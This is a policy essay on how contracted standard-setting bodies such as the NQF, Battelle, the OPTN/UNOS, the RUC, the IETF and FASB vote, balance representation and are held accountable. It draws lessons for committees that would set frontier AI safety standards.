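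The NQF later shifted power from its members towards its committees. In fall 2017 it replaced the members' vote with an opportunity to register support or opposition during the comment period. The NQF's *Committee Guidebook for the NQF Measure Endorsement Process* (2021) describes a comment period of at least 16 weeks, which opened about ten weeks before the committee met. To be recommended, a measure needed support from more than 60% of the committee's voting members on each of three criteria (importance, scientific acceptability and use) and again overall. A measure could therefore fail because a minority had doubts about one criterion. The committee had to vote again on any measure without consensus.

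### What Battelle changed

According to the Partnership for Quality Measurement's *Endorsement & Maintenance*, Battelle divides each endorsement committee into an Advisory Group of 35 to 40 people, who comment on the measures, and a Recommendation Group of 20 to 25, who vote on them. New members spend two years in the Advisory Group and their third and last year in the Recommendation Group. This gives patients with no background in statistics time to learn before they vote, but it also means they leave soon after getting used to voting.

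Battelle also raised the threshold. A measure now needs at least 75% agreement for endorsement, according to CMS, the HHS agency that runs Medicare. The committee can attach conditions for the developer to address before the next review, which may win over some members who would otherwise vote no.

Other things being equal, the higher threshold makes endorsement harder, but some measures drop out before the vote, at a stage the pages of voting rules don't cover. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), developers submitted 92 measures to Battelle in 2025 and 59 reached committee review, so more than a third never came to a vote under the 75% rule. Comparing endorsement rates before and after 2023 would not isolate the effect of the threshold, because Battelle also changed who votes.

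### A committee of 20

On a 20-seat committee where industry holds 8 seats and everyone votes, a proposal that needs at least 60% approval must get 12 votes. Nine members can block it, so industry cannot do so alone. If the threshold is 75%, the proposal needs 15 votes and 6 members can block it, so industry can veto it with two votes to spare.

The NQF required *more than* 60%, which in a committee of 20 means 13 votes, so an industry group with 8 members could block a decision. Under a rule of "at least 60%", 12 votes would be enough, and the same group would have no veto.

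| Share that must agree | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Industry votes needed if all others agree: 8 industry seats | Industry votes needed if all others agree: 6 industry seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 60% (NQF) | 13 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| At least two-thirds (ANSI's example) | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| At least 75% (Battelle) | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The last column is there because eight industry seats would exceed ANSI's historical limit for a safety standard, which allows six in a committee of 20. Under the two-thirds vote that ANSI gives as an example, a group with no more than a third of the seats can't block a proposal that everyone else supports. But if approval requires 75%, six industry members could block it, so a committee could meet the usual test of balance and still give industry a veto.

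Abstentions can have the same effect. Suppose that industry has six seats and votes no, and three of the other 14 members abstain. Eleven of the 17 votes cast are in favour, or just under 65%, so the proposal fails ANSI's two-thirds test. A public member who abstains because she doesn't feel qualified to judge a technical question therefore helps the proposal's opponents.

This assumes that industry votes as a bloc, which it may not. A large AI developer might welcome an expensive test that smaller rivals could not afford, and under the NQF's rule a single defector would be enough to pass it. A group that can block a proposal may never need to, because drafters who expect it to do so will soften the text beforehand. Voting records can therefore show near-unanimity even when one side got most of what it wanted.

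### When the vote fails

Whether a veto helps developers or their critics depends on what happens if the committee fails to agree. Suppose the committee, with eight industry seats and a 75% threshold, considers a rule that developers must hold back any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. If developers may release such models until the rule passes, six industry members can preserve that freedom by voting against it.

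Now suppose that a developer may not release a new frontier model until the committee approves it. A failed vote keeps the model off the market, so any six cautious members can block its release, even if all eight industry members and six others vote for it. The threshold and the membership are the same in both cases. Whether a supermajority rule favours caution or release therefore depends on the outcome that the law or the contract sets for a failed vote.

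Defaults also matter for existing rules, because a veto protects a rule that stays in force until the committee changes it, but helps opponents of a rule that expires unless renewed. Under ANSI's rules, approval of a standard generally lapses after ten years unless the committee reaches consensus to reaffirm or revise it. In limited circumstances, a committee can also approve a provisional standard by a two-thirds vote in as little as two weeks, without first trying to resolve objections. The provisional standard lasts at most two years. This faster route might suit a field that moves as quickly as AI, but it would let opponents get rid of a standard by withholding their votes until it expired.

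The organisation has to state the default clearly, which Battelle's rules fail to do. For measures that are already endorsed, CMS lists 75% agreement as one ground for removing endorsement. But under a note to the same entry, measures that fall short of 75% are not endorsed. If 60% of the committee wants to keep the readmission measure, it would keep its endorsement under the listed ground but lose it under the note.

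### Why an equal seat is not equal influence

Each member of the committee of 20 has one vote, but some have staff to help them. In Updegrove's account, based mainly on information technology, vendors have the most to gain or lose from a standard and usually invest the most in writing it. They can submit text for the draft, comment throughout the process and form alliances to get their material into the final version. Whoever writes the draft has an advantage beyond their vote, because everyone else has to find any problems in the text, explain them and propose something better.

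This work takes time and money. In industry consortia, Updegrove put top-tier membership dues in 2006 at typically $10,000 to $50,000 a year, with a few reaching $1 million. Those dues often bought a seat on the governing board or a say in who filled its seats. Battelle charges nothing for membership, but members of its committees that advise on measures for Medicare programmes should expect to spend about 40 to 60 hours a year on the work, according to the Partnership for Quality Measurement. That is harder for a patient, who may have to do it in the evenings, than for a hospital association, which can assign a salaried analyst.

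Consumers and purchasers of health care together held a simple majority of the at-large seats on the NQF's board, an unusually strong formal position, but they needed help to use it. The Consumer-Purchaser Alliance, a coalition of more than 50 consumer groups, unions and employers, recruited and supported representatives from 2003 to 2018. The Pacific Business Group on Health's *The Legacy of the Consumer-Purchaser Alliance* reports that the alliance supported people in hundreds of positions on more than 30 committees, at the NQF and elsewhere. In the early years these representatives had little support and limited expertise, while hospitals, doctors' groups and insurers could draw on staff whose core business was health care.

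The Alliance's staff gave technical advice and explained the politics of each committee, including what the other parties wanted. This was especially useful in debates about readmissions and about whether to adjust hospitals' scores for patients' poverty. If a hospital's representative presents a statistical model to support such an adjustment, a patient representative without an analyst can object that the adjustment might hide bad care, but she can't check the model. The Alliance found that this moral argument was more persuasive than attacks on the statistics. It also concluded that education alone was often not enough, and that its members engaged better when it gave them a specific request to make.

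The Pacific Business Group on Health co-chaired the Alliance, so it is describing its own success. Its explanation of why representatives needed help is more convincing than its claims about what the help achieved, because the explanation involves admitting a weakness and Mathematica separately recommended training and technical support at the NQF. The coalition's members also had interests that don't always coincide. Ford, Intel and Xerox took part as employers that buy health insurance, and an employer may want cheaper care when a patient wants more care.

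A group with a strong position in one body can also lose influence if the other side moves to another. The Hospital Quality Alliance, a separate coalition, chose which NQF-endorsed measures to recommend. Consumers and purchasers were a minority there, and it declined to adopt some of the measures they had supported at the NQF. In a similar group that dealt with doctors, consumers and purchasers joined insurers to block measures that tested only basic competence, because they considered them too weak. Industry has the same blocking power in the committee of 20.

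The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, funded the Alliance with help from participating organisations. Such support is usually voluntary. ANSI does not require standards developers to fund consumers' participation, though some do (ANSI, 2025). ANSI's own fund for consumer participants began only in May 2022.

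## Does representation change the rules? The evidence

Counting seats shows which groups could pass or block a rule, but not whether committees with different members would write different rules from the same technical evidence. If a committee of surgeons and a committee of patients would rank the waiting list in the same order after seeing the same survival data, balanced membership may make a rule easier to accept but has little effect on its content.

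The ideal test would give the same question to two committees that differ only in their members. Nobody runs that experiment on organ allocation or medical prices, so researchers look for situations that come close. The results are hard to interpret because experts often have a stake in the decision. If heart procedures get higher prices when cardiologists sit on the committee, the cardiologists may have favoured their own specialty, or they may have known better what the work involves.

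### Organ allocation

Weimer's *Medical Governance* (2010), a book on the OPTN, gives the most favourable account of a contracted body. He argues that the network is more efficient, more nimble and better at basing decisions on evidence than a public agency, and that it protects the public interest better than for-profit organisations do. The book is a case study of one network, and no public agency allocates organs alongside it, so the comparison with an agency rests on Weimer's judgment of how one would have done. The network's slow policymaking in recent years also weakens his claim that it is nimble.

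The dispute over livers was about geography. The OPTN grew out of voluntary sharing among hospitals, and its rules generally offered an organ first to patients in the donor's local area, then to the region and then to the rest of the country. A liver could therefore go to a local patient ahead of a much sicker one outside the area. Doctors could study how well livers survive a journey and how many patients die on each list, but a hospital with plenty of local donors would still have reason to oppose a rule that sent some of its livers elsewhere. This conflict added to the resistance to HHS's 1998 regulation, which pressed for wider sharing.

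The OPTN reduced the role of geography in steps. *The Geography of Life and Death*, a study of the liver rules, covers an eight-year process that ended in 2020. The OPTN replaced local areas and regions with acuity circles, which account for how sick patients are and how far they are from the donor's hospital. It also centralised decisions about exceptions to the severity index, the score that estimates how urgently a patient needs a liver. The study finds that the OPTN made extensive use of medical evidence.

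But lawsuits explain the timing better than medical evidence does. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old in New York who needed a lung transplant, sued HHS. The lung policy gave first priority to candidates in the donor's local area, even if a sicker patient was waiting just outside it. Within days, the OPTN's executive committee replaced the local area with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. The committee had learned little about lungs in the previous month, but HHS now had to defend the old boundary in court, and its own regulation barred allocation by place of residence except where other goals, such as avoiding wasted organs, required it. After liver patients sued in 2018, the government told the OPTN to drop the same boundaries from its liver policy.

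So evidence helped the liver committee choose a replacement, but pressure from the courts and the government largely determined whether and when there would be one. The OPTN had been working on wider sharing for years and might have adopted it anyway, though the lung case suggests that this would have taken much longer.

Kidney allocation better shows how data and values combine. Under the category system, the 20% of patients with the longest predicted survival after a transplant get the highest priority for the best 20% of kidneys. Statisticians can predict survival, but they can't establish that a good kidney should go to someone likely to use it for decades rather than to an older patient who has waited longer. The cut-off also gives a patient just inside the top 20% much better access to these kidneys than one just outside it, a difference that no medical fact supports. The rules had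 grown to 132 such categories for kidneys and 367 for livers, according to Weimer.

Continuous distribution, the framework the OPTN chose in 2018, replaces the categories with a single score for each patient. In simplified form:

priority = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x rates the patient on one attribute, such as medical urgency or expected survival, and each w is that attribute's weight. Suppose Ana scores 90 for urgency and 40 for survival, while Ben scores 50 and 80. With weights of 0.6 on urgency and 0.4 on survival, Ana gets 70 points and Ben 62. If the committee swaps the weights, Ben gets the kidney, with 68 points to Ana's 60. The registry of transplant patients can supply most of the ratings, but someone has to choose the weights.

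In the meetings Weimer observed, members always discussed values explicitly, but they could not separate values from predictions about the effects of each set of weights. The OPTN commissioned a survey that inferred weights from the preferences of transplant professionals and the public. The survey had some influence on the lung policy. For the other organs, it became more useful for drawing comments from people outside the committees. Committees also used software from MIT researchers to search for weights that would produce the results they wanted. They used it sparingly for lungs and much more for the other organs.

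This suggests that a body can bring outside values into a technical rule without giving everyone a seat. *Rare Opportunity* (Weimer 2025) also treats the change as a test of whether stakeholders can make radical reforms as well as small ones. His observations can't show what a committee with different members would have chosen, and observers of open meetings miss whatever members settle beforehand.

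### The doctors who advise Medicare on prices

Medicare pays doctors about $70 billion a year, at prices that depend partly on how much work each procedure takes. It relies on the RUC, a committee convened by the American Medical Association, to judge that work. A specialty society surveys its members about the time and difficulty of a procedure, proposes a value and defends it before the committee, which approves values by a two-thirds vote. Medicare has historically accepted about 90% of the RUC's recommendations, although the RUC only advises and so is not strictly a contracted standard-setting body.

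Chan and Dickstein (2018), in *Industry Input in Policymaking*, examined 4,423 proposals that the committee considered between 1992 and 2013. They wanted to know whether a proposal did better when the committee's financial interests resembled those of the societies behind it. To measure this, they calculated what share of each specialty's work consists of each procedure. Two specialties with identical shares would gain or lose in the same proportion from any change in prices. The "affiliation" between specialties s and r is the distance between their shares, with a minus sign so that a higher number means closer interests:

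a(s, r) = −√ Σᵢ (σᵢₛ − σᵢᵣ)²

Here σᵢₛ is procedure i's share of specialty s's work. For a whole proposal, they paired each committee member with the closest proposing specialty and took the average. The measure picks up alliances that a count of seats would miss. A hand surgeon may support a high price for a spinal operation that she never performs, because hand surgery and orthopaedics share many other procedures and the price of one procedure can affect the prices of related ones.

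Raising affiliation by one standard deviation raised the recommended price by about 10%, and moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of affiliation raised it by 17%. These estimates come from comparing proposals at the same meeting, after adjusting for which specialties usually perform the procedure. The journal version, *Industry Input in Policy Making* (Chan and Dickstein, 2019), reports the same 10%.

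Chan and Dickstein think it unlikely that the committee priced some procedures generously just because it knew more about them. The differences in affiliation came mostly from which societies made the proposal, and changes in the committee's membership accounted for less than 4% of the variation. Many societies could have joined a given proposal, and whether one did may have depended on something as mundane as having staff free to run a survey. They found no sign that societies waited for meetings where the committee would be friendlier. The estimate would still be too high if societies tended to join proposals for procedures that deserved a high price for reasons the data don't capture.

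In the study's simulations, giving every proposal the same affiliation would shift about $1.3 billion a year in Medicare payments between specialties. Emergency medicine, which bills under codes that other specialties rarely use, would gain 17%. Allocating committee seats by the number of doctors in each specialty would shift much less. Internal medicine would go from an average of 1.5 seats to 4, yet its revenue would rise by less than 1%, because surgeons already share its interest in the price of an office visit. This last result is an extrapolation, since the study observed far more variation in proposers than in members. Still, it suggests that reformers should consider whose incomes rise and fall together before deciding who gets a seat.

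Affiliation also affected how much evidence societies gathered. Those with closer ties to the committee surveyed about a third fewer doctors. Chan and Dickstein distinguish information the committee can check (hard) from information it can't (soft), such as a surgeon's sense that one operation is more taxing than another. A sceptical committee forces proposers to bring hard evidence, while a sympathetic one may hear more honest soft information, because proposers have less reason to exaggerate to people who want roughly the same thing.

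The paper tests whether the soft information was any good by looking at private insurers, who don't have to copy Medicare. Private prices followed Medicare price changes that came from the RUC with a coefficient of 0.89, against 0.40 for other Medicare changes, and followed slightly more closely when affiliation was high. Insurers also seemed to discount the level of these prices, as if they valued the information but corrected for the bias. The evidence is clever but indirect, since insurers might follow the RUC for reasons other than its accuracy. The extra effect of high affiliation is also small.

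### Commercial stakes and delay

Most standards are harder to compare than prices because they have no single number that an interested party wants to push up. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) therefore measured how long standards took to develop at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The private-sector share of IETF participants grew from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

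In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a rival design and all must agree on one. Some delay is useful, because the designs improve while members argue. But a member may also hold out in the hope that its own design will win. Simcoe shows that the committee takes too long, on average, only if two conditions both hold: the winner gains something the others don't, and members have no easy way to compensate the losers.

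Simcoe's data cover 2,601 drafts from 249 committees. For each committee he calculated his "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations. Simply comparing committees would mislead if the more commercial ones also tackled harder problems, so he also used a second kind of IETF document, which goes through the same process but does not get the IETF's endorsement. Nobody gains much by blocking these documents, so they show how long ordinary review takes.

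Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any change for the unendorsed documents. Commercial participation in the committees rose by 30 points in the 1990s, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. The estimate is 5.4 days for comparisons within the same committee and 12.3 days after correcting for authors who moved contested drafts off the standards track, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

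Standards from university and nonprofit authors took about five months longer still, compared with unendorsed documents, although this estimate is much less certain within a single committee. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade. A company can give way on one standard in return for help with another, while an academic may care about only one. A voting public-interest member of a safety committee could face the same problem.

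Simcoe's study does not directly show whether the standards got worse. Hard bargaining can lead to a better design or to a muddle that includes everybody's favourite feature. Farrell and Simcoe analyse this trade-off in theory in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*. Delay can help to select good proposals when only the sponsors know their quality. But letting a neutral party break deadlocks can work better than either waiting or choosing at random, even if that party has no special knowledge of the proposals. A government agency could reserve that role for itself in a contract.

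### Members' backgrounds

Seats on FASB, the accounting board, go to individuals, and the board is small enough for researchers to study each member's background. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) collected biographies of all 39 people who served on the board from 1973 to 2007 and of the 41 SEC commissioners from the same years, and compared them with 149 draft standards.

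Allen and Ramanna used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms to score whether each draft reduced reliability or increased relevance, two qualities that can conflict in accounting. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that seldom changes hands. Recording $100 is reliable, because anyone can check the receipt. An estimate of today's value is more relevant to an investor, but the bank has to make a judgment and may overstate the value.

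Boards with more members from investment banking and investment management proposed drafts that gave up reliability for relevance. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of such members was associated with a rise in the measure of lost reliability equal to about 74% of its average, and with a similar rise in the measure of added relevance. That share rose from zero in the early 1990s to just under 30% in 2007. Unexpectedly, a background in auditing made no detectable difference. Boards with more Democratic donors appeared to favour reliability, but this effect disappeared once the analysis included professional backgrounds.

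Audit firms have their own interests, so Allen and Ramanna also had two research assistants score the drafts without knowing the study's purpose. The main result held, and it also held when they removed any one board member from the data. They can't determine why the board changed. Finance was growing throughout the economy in those years, and political pressure for current values in company accounts may also have put financiers on the board. In that case, the pressure worked through the appointments, and the new members were not an independent cause.

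Chakravarthy (2014), in *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB*, gives a reason to look at how members are appointed. Organisations representing groups such as auditors sponsor the foundation that picks FASB's members. He compared 762 votes by members with the positions of the organisations representing their groups. Members selected after the board completed its guiding framework in 1985 voted less like their sponsors, and more like one another, than earlier members had. In 149 votes on later standards about current values, all but one dissent explicitly called for even greater use of them.

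He tested whether members' views converged after they joined and concluded that they did not, though he could not observe how the foundation selected members. A board may therefore satisfy a balance rule by including an auditor, a company accountant and an investor who all hold the same opinion. Who appoints the members may matter as much as which categories the rule requires.

### When domination by insiders helps

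Most of this evidence presents industry influence as a drawback, perhaps offset by better information. But Thaw (2014) argues in *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* that regulated organisations can dominate the drafting of a rule and make it better for the public. His example is the security rule for health data under HIPAA, the American health insurance law of 1996. A committee of interested parties advised on the rule, and by his account its members used their expertise to get strong protections, even though these would cost their own organisations more.

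Thaw compares this with negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency invites affected parties to agree on a draft regulation. He thinks private interests can too easily take over that process, because a party can threaten to delay or collapse it. He concludes from the contrast that capture can serve the public under three conditions. First, the legislature must require the government to adopt the committee's recommendations, and the committee must include less biased experts alongside private interests. Second, the committee's procedures must be loose enough that no faction can capture it from within. Third, members must get something worthwhile from taking part besides the chance to advance their own interests.

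The second condition is hard to reconcile with the formal safeguards of consensus. Every appeal and supermajority requirement gives an outvoted company another way to delay the process, so a body that follows the usual rules closely may fail Thaw's test. The first condition gives the committee great power, which is safe only if the other two conditions are met.

Thaw presents one case, which he picked because it turned out well and which he thinks Congress may have created by accident. It shows that industry members don't always weaken a rule, but one case can't establish how often they refrain or that his three conditions explain why they refrained here. He asks for more experiments.

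Chan and Dickstein reach a related condition with a model in which the government chooses how far a committee should share the industry's bias. If the bias is small, the best committee shares it fully, because the gain in honest communication outweighs the distortion. If the bias is large, the committee should have the government's own preferences. The more easily industry can produce checkable evidence, the less the committee should share its bias. By this reasoning, the health security committee may have worked because hospitals and insurers also wanted to keep patients' data safe and differed from the legislature mainly over cost.

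### What carries over to a field with few firms

Chan and Dickstein's mechanism should apply to frontier AI, but the size of their estimate should not. Their result depends on overlapping interests, which someone counting RUC seats can miss. An AI standards committee would make the same mistake if it treated cloud companies as independent of the AI developers who rent their computers. The analysis would be hard to repeat for AI because it needed dozens of specialties and thousands of proposals. A field with five or six leading developers might produce a few standards a year, usually with the same firms involved.

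The bias could also be larger in AI. Medicare pays doctors from a limited budget, so a generous price for one specialty leaves less for the others, which gives them some reason to object. AI developers don't share a budget, so they may all benefit if a committee sets a lenient capability threshold (the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model). A large developer might still want a stricter threshold to burden its rivals, but that is a less dependable check than a fixed budget.

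The finding about hard evidence applies well to frontier AI. A committee friendly to developers will probably ask them for less testing, as the RUC accepted smaller surveys from groups it was friendly with. Where outsiders can rerun a test, the body loses little by limiting developers' influence and insisting on results. Developers have a better claim to influence where the relevant knowledge is tacit, such as judging whether a model's odd behaviour during a test is caused by the test itself.

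Simcoe's result applies most directly to disputes about method, in which each company wants its own testing software to become the standard. It applies less well to disputes about how much danger to accept. Companies at the IETF ultimately wanted a standard because their products had to work together. AI developers that are allowed to release models without a safety rule don't need one, so delay could be their goal in bargaining rather than just a side effect.

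The organ committees' use of evidence is the hardest thing to transfer to AI. Their records followed nearly every transplant candidate in the country over time, so they could see how earlier rules had worked. An AI committee trying to prevent a rare catastrophe has no comparable record. More of its decisions will therefore depend on judgment, and members' backgrounds could matter more. Thaw's third condition is also difficult to meet in a field with few employers, because members who expect to look for their next job among the developers have a reason to please them, and no balance rule can remove it.

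## Accountability: who can call the body to account, and how

Some members of a body will have reasons to favour the organisations they write rules for, however carefully they are chosen, so someone outside the body has to be able to question its decisions and act on bad ones. The OPTN, a private rule-maker, answers to HHS, Congress and the courts. Critics often call such bodies "unaccountable", usually meaning that they answer to the wrong people or for the wrong things, or that nothing happens when their answers are poor.

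### Six questions

In *Structuring a “Dense Complexity”*, the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw (2005) makes such complaints more precise by asking six questions about any arrangement: who must answer, to whom, for what, through what process, by what standard and with what effect. For example, voters can remove a governor for any reason, while a judge can overturn an official's decision only for breaking the law and normally leaves the official in the job. Mashaw thinks it is always literally false that bureaucrats are unaccountable, because everyone answers to somebody for something. A useful critic has to say which of the six answers is wrong.

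For the OPTN, the answers depend on who is asking:

| Who can call the OPTN to account | For what | How | By what standard | With what effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS as customer | Contracted tasks | Monitoring, renewal decisions | The contract | Fewer tasks, no renewal, termination |
| HHS as regulator | Organ policies | The Secretary's review | The organ statute and regulation | An order to revise the policy |
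| Congress | Anything that troubles its members | Inquiries, subpoenas, hearings | Political judgment | A new statute, more or less money |
| Courts | Harm to people with a right to sue | Lawsuits | The law | Compensation, or an order to change a policy |
| Patients and other outsiders | Policies and practices | Public comments, complaints to the Secretary | Their own | None, unless the board or the Secretary acts |

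Patients have the most at stake but the least power. A patient who thinks the liver formula gives too much weight to distance can comment and complain, but to get it changed she has to persuade the board or the Secretary, or find a legal fault and sue.

HHS also has less control over UNOS than it appears to. Mashaw points out that a superior in a government office supervises continuously and can redo a bad decision, remove the official who made it and reorganise the office. HHS has no such power over an analyst at UNOS. It can enforce the contract or buy from someone else, so it depends partly on the market. Mashaw counts market competition as a form of accountability, but he cites an objection from Richard Mulgan, who reserves the word for people with a right to instruct their agents. If nobody else bids for the contract, the disagreement has little practical importance, because the market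 then doesn't discipline the contracted body.

A current lawsuit raises the third question, what the body must answer for. In a proposed class action, patients claim that UNOS prolonged Black patients' waits for kidneys by encouraging hospitals to use a flawed race-based adjustment when measuring kidney function. UNOS asked to leave the case in September 2026, arguing that the network's policy was "silent" on how to calculate the scores (Riley, 2026, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*). The dispute is partly about whether a standard-setting body is responsible for practices that its standard allows but does not require.

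Mashaw (2006), in *Accountability and Institutional Design*, adds that many arguments about accountability are really about what an institution is for. UNOS, for example, defended its performance by pointing to a record number of transplants in 2023, while its critics were also concerned with safety and technology. More reporting would not settle which of these matters most.

### Whether partial checks add up

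No check in the table is strong enough by itself. Freeman (2000), in *The Private Role in Public Governance*, argues that overlapping checks can produce enough "aggregate accountability" even where government control is loose. These can include the body's own procedures, market pressure, professional norms, outside monitors and the threat that an agency will regulate if the body performs badly. Freeman looks beyond formal supervision because it can reassure people without giving them much information. Virtually every arrangement she examined, in fields from nursing homes to prisons, had some official supervision or licensing, but this alone gave little assurance of fairness or sound policy.

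Freeman expects contracts to contribute a good deal to accountability but notes that they are difficult to draft. A detailed contract gives the government something to measure but may not fit changing conditions, while a loose one can adapt but is hard to monitor. She also asks whether the people a contract is meant to benefit should be able to sue when the contractor breaks it. For the organ network, this would give patients a more direct route than complaining to the Secretary, but their lawsuits could disrupt a service that other patients depend on.

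The argument depends heavily on whether the checks are independent. Suppose four overseers each miss 30% of serious errors. If they work independently, all four will miss a given error less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). If the last three accept whatever the first approved, the combined miss rate is still 30%, even though the public believes that four organisations have checked the work.

*Supervising Outsourcing* (Mendelson 2017) describes a case in which a government agency used an industry's own process as a reason to reduce public checks on a rule. In 2015 an Interior Department bureau proposed a rule for cranes on offshore drilling platforms, based on a standard from the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association. The bureau shortened the public comment period to 30 days, partly because the institute had already reviewed the standard extensively, although the bureau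 gave no details of that review. It also assumed that companies were already complying, because their industry had written the standard. The rule therefore seemed to impose no new costs, and the bureau published it without an economic analysis or a White House review.

Mendelson explains why even a conscientious official might do this. Using private work saves the agency money, companies are more likely to comply with rules they helped write, and the agency can still take credit for the result. But the agency may lose the staff who could have judged the work. Mashaw reports that federal civilian employees' share of the American workforce was about a third smaller at the end of the Clinton administration than at the end of Eisenhower's, although the government's responsibilities had grown enormously. An agency that contracts out because it is short of staff may therefore have too few people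 to supervise the contractor.

Agencies rarely overrule private bodies. Mendelson found only 18 rules, out of thousands, in which an agency had modified the private standard it adopted. In 2015, the Agriculture Department accredited nearly 80 domestic certifiers of organic food, and it had revoked the accreditation of just two by then. She acknowledges that the private bodies may simply have done good work. She writes mainly about arrangements without a contract, and a contract gives an agency more ways to control the private body. But a contract doesn't give the agency expertise, and it may even make the agency lose expertise faster.

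So Freeman's case holds only if at least some overseers gather their own information. An overseer who reruns the body's analysis or interviews former staff can find things that the body missed or hid, whereas the body's minutes contain only what it chose to record.

### The CareFusion payments

In January 2014 the US Justice Department announced that CareFusion, which made the skin antiseptic ChloraPrep, would pay $40.1 million to settle a lawsuit. According to the department's *CareFusion to Pay the Government $40.1 Million*, the government alleged that the company paid $11.6 million in kickbacks to a doctor while he co-chaired the NQF's Safe Practices Committee, under agreements CareFusion's predecessor had made in 2008. The government contended that the payments were meant to get him to recommend and promote ChloraPrep and to arrange for health care providers to buy it.

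The $40.1 million also settled claims that CareFusion had promoted ChloraPrep for unapproved uses between September 2009 and August 2011, so it doesn't measure the harm from these payments alone. The federal government shared the money with the states, and about $2.07 million went to New York, according to the New York Attorney General's *AG Schneiderman Announces 40M Settlement Resolving Fraud Allegations* (2014). CareFusion did not admit wrongdoing, as WBUR's *Patient Safety Scandal* (2014) reported, and there was no finding of liability. A spokesperson said settling was in the best interest of the company and its shareholders, according to Fierce Biotech's *CareFusion gives up $40M to settle surgical product kickback lawsuit*.

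The Justice Department did not claim in its announcement that the payments had changed any of the committee's recommendations. The allegation is still serious, because hospitals follow such a committee in the belief that its members are judging the evidence, and they can't easily tell when a member has another motive.

CareFusion's former vice president of regulatory affairs for infection prevention brought the lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. Her share was $3.26 million. The case number dates from 2010, so she sued more than three years before the public learned of the settlement.

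Mashaw's questions show that this was only an indirect check on the NQF. The company answered to the Justice Department for alleged fraud against public health programmes, and paid to settle. The case did not require the NQF to explain how it had checked its co-chair's interests, and the settlement did not reopen the committee's recommendations. The NQF's contract with HHS would not by itself have revealed a volunteer's outside income either.

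In one sense the case supports Freeman, because a check from outside the contract worked where supervision might have failed. But it worked because an insider knew about the payments and the law gave her a financial reason to report them. A body that wants to find such payments itself needs more than a disclosure form, because a dishonest member can lie on one. Federal officials can face criminal penalties for taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. Mendelson notes that private people who do public work are often exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules that bind officials, so the contract or a statute has to impose equivalent rules.

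### The organ contract after 1986

UNOS held the organ contract from 1986, and for most of that time HHS had no real alternative. The Senate Finance Committee opened a bipartisan inquiry in 2020, subpoenaed documents from UNOS and questioned its chief executive at a public hearing in August 2022. Senators complained about old technology, organs lost or delayed in transit, and weak oversight of the local procurement organisations. Congress then passed the Securing the U.S. Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Act, signed in September 2023, which opened the work to several contractors.

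Until the OPTN's board separated from UNOS in August 2024, its directors were responsible both for UNOS and for judging how well UNOS served the network, so in Mashaw's terms the body answered partly to itself. A separate board can in principle tell HHS that a contractor is performing poorly without criticising its own organisation.

In September 2024 HRSA hired several contractors at once, for the first time in 40 years according to HRSA (2024). Deloitte was to improve communications and Guidehouse Digital budgeting and financial management, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *HRSA Modernizes Nation’s Organ Transplant System, Ends Current Contract Monopoly*. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS shifts organ transplant network to multi-vendor model* reported that UNOS supported the modernisation but objected to the word "monopoly" as implying that organ donation was or should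 be a market.

UNOS was partly right. Rival national waiting lists would not benefit patients and would make it harder to offer each organ to the person with the strongest claim. But a single list doesn't need a permanent operator, and HHS can invite companies to compete to run it.

HHS, through HRSA, used the next contract, in late 2025, to narrow UNOS's role. UNOS kept the matching system but lost its work on patient safety and its support for the policy committees. HRSA's *Continuity of Patient Safety Activities for the OPTN* attributes the changes to the 2023 act and to congressional hearings after serious safety incidents. UNOS said it had repeatedly asked for terms to manage the transition and HRSA had declined. Its support for patient safety, member compliance and policy was to stop on 29 December 2025, and it said the contract gave it no authority to help whoever took over.

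HRSA awarded the patient safety and compliance work on 29 May 2026, five months after that date. The contract went to General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), working with Arbor Research, and was worth $8.6 million for up to a year, according to HRSA (2026). HRSA awarded the contract for policy and committee support on 27 July. The dates show that HRSA took the work away from UNOS long before it awarded the new contracts. They don't show that anyone came to harm, and UNOS had an obvious interest in making its removal look risky.

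### Why the main sanction is hard to use

Ending the contract is the strongest sanction a department has as a customer. A simple inequality shows why the threat can be empty. Let V be the value of a contractor's service and S the cost of switching, including the risk that something goes wrong on the way. A department that weighs only these costs and benefits replaces its contractor if:

V(new) − V(old) > S

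The current contractor can therefore be worse than a rival by almost as much as S and still keep its job. Suppose a rival would provide $50 million more in value over five years, but building new software and retraining hospital staff would cost $60 million. The department should keep the worse contractor, and if the contractor understands this, it has little reason to improve. In organ matching, S also includes transplants that might not take place during a failed changeover, which no official wants to risk.

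S rises when the contractor owns the software or has expertise that nobody else has. Splitting the contract avoids part of this problem, because some tasks are much easier to move than others. The patient safety work attracted four bidders, according to *GDIT wins HHS HRSA Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) Support task* (2026), from the trade site OrangeSlices AI. UNOS kept the matching system and said this showed that HRSA still relied on it for some of the most critical work. UNOS has an interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to dispute. For AI standards, the equivalent of the matching system might be a private library of tests and the secure computers used to run them on developers' models.

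Splitting the work also makes Mashaw's first question harder to answer. Suppose a kidney goes to the wrong patient. The board may have approved an ambiguous rule, its support contractor may have described the rule badly to the programmers, UNOS may have coded it wrongly, and GDIT may have overlooked an earlier complaint. Each can blame the others. HRSA now needs people who understand the whole system well enough to trace the error. It needed them less when it could hold UNOS responsible for nearly everything.

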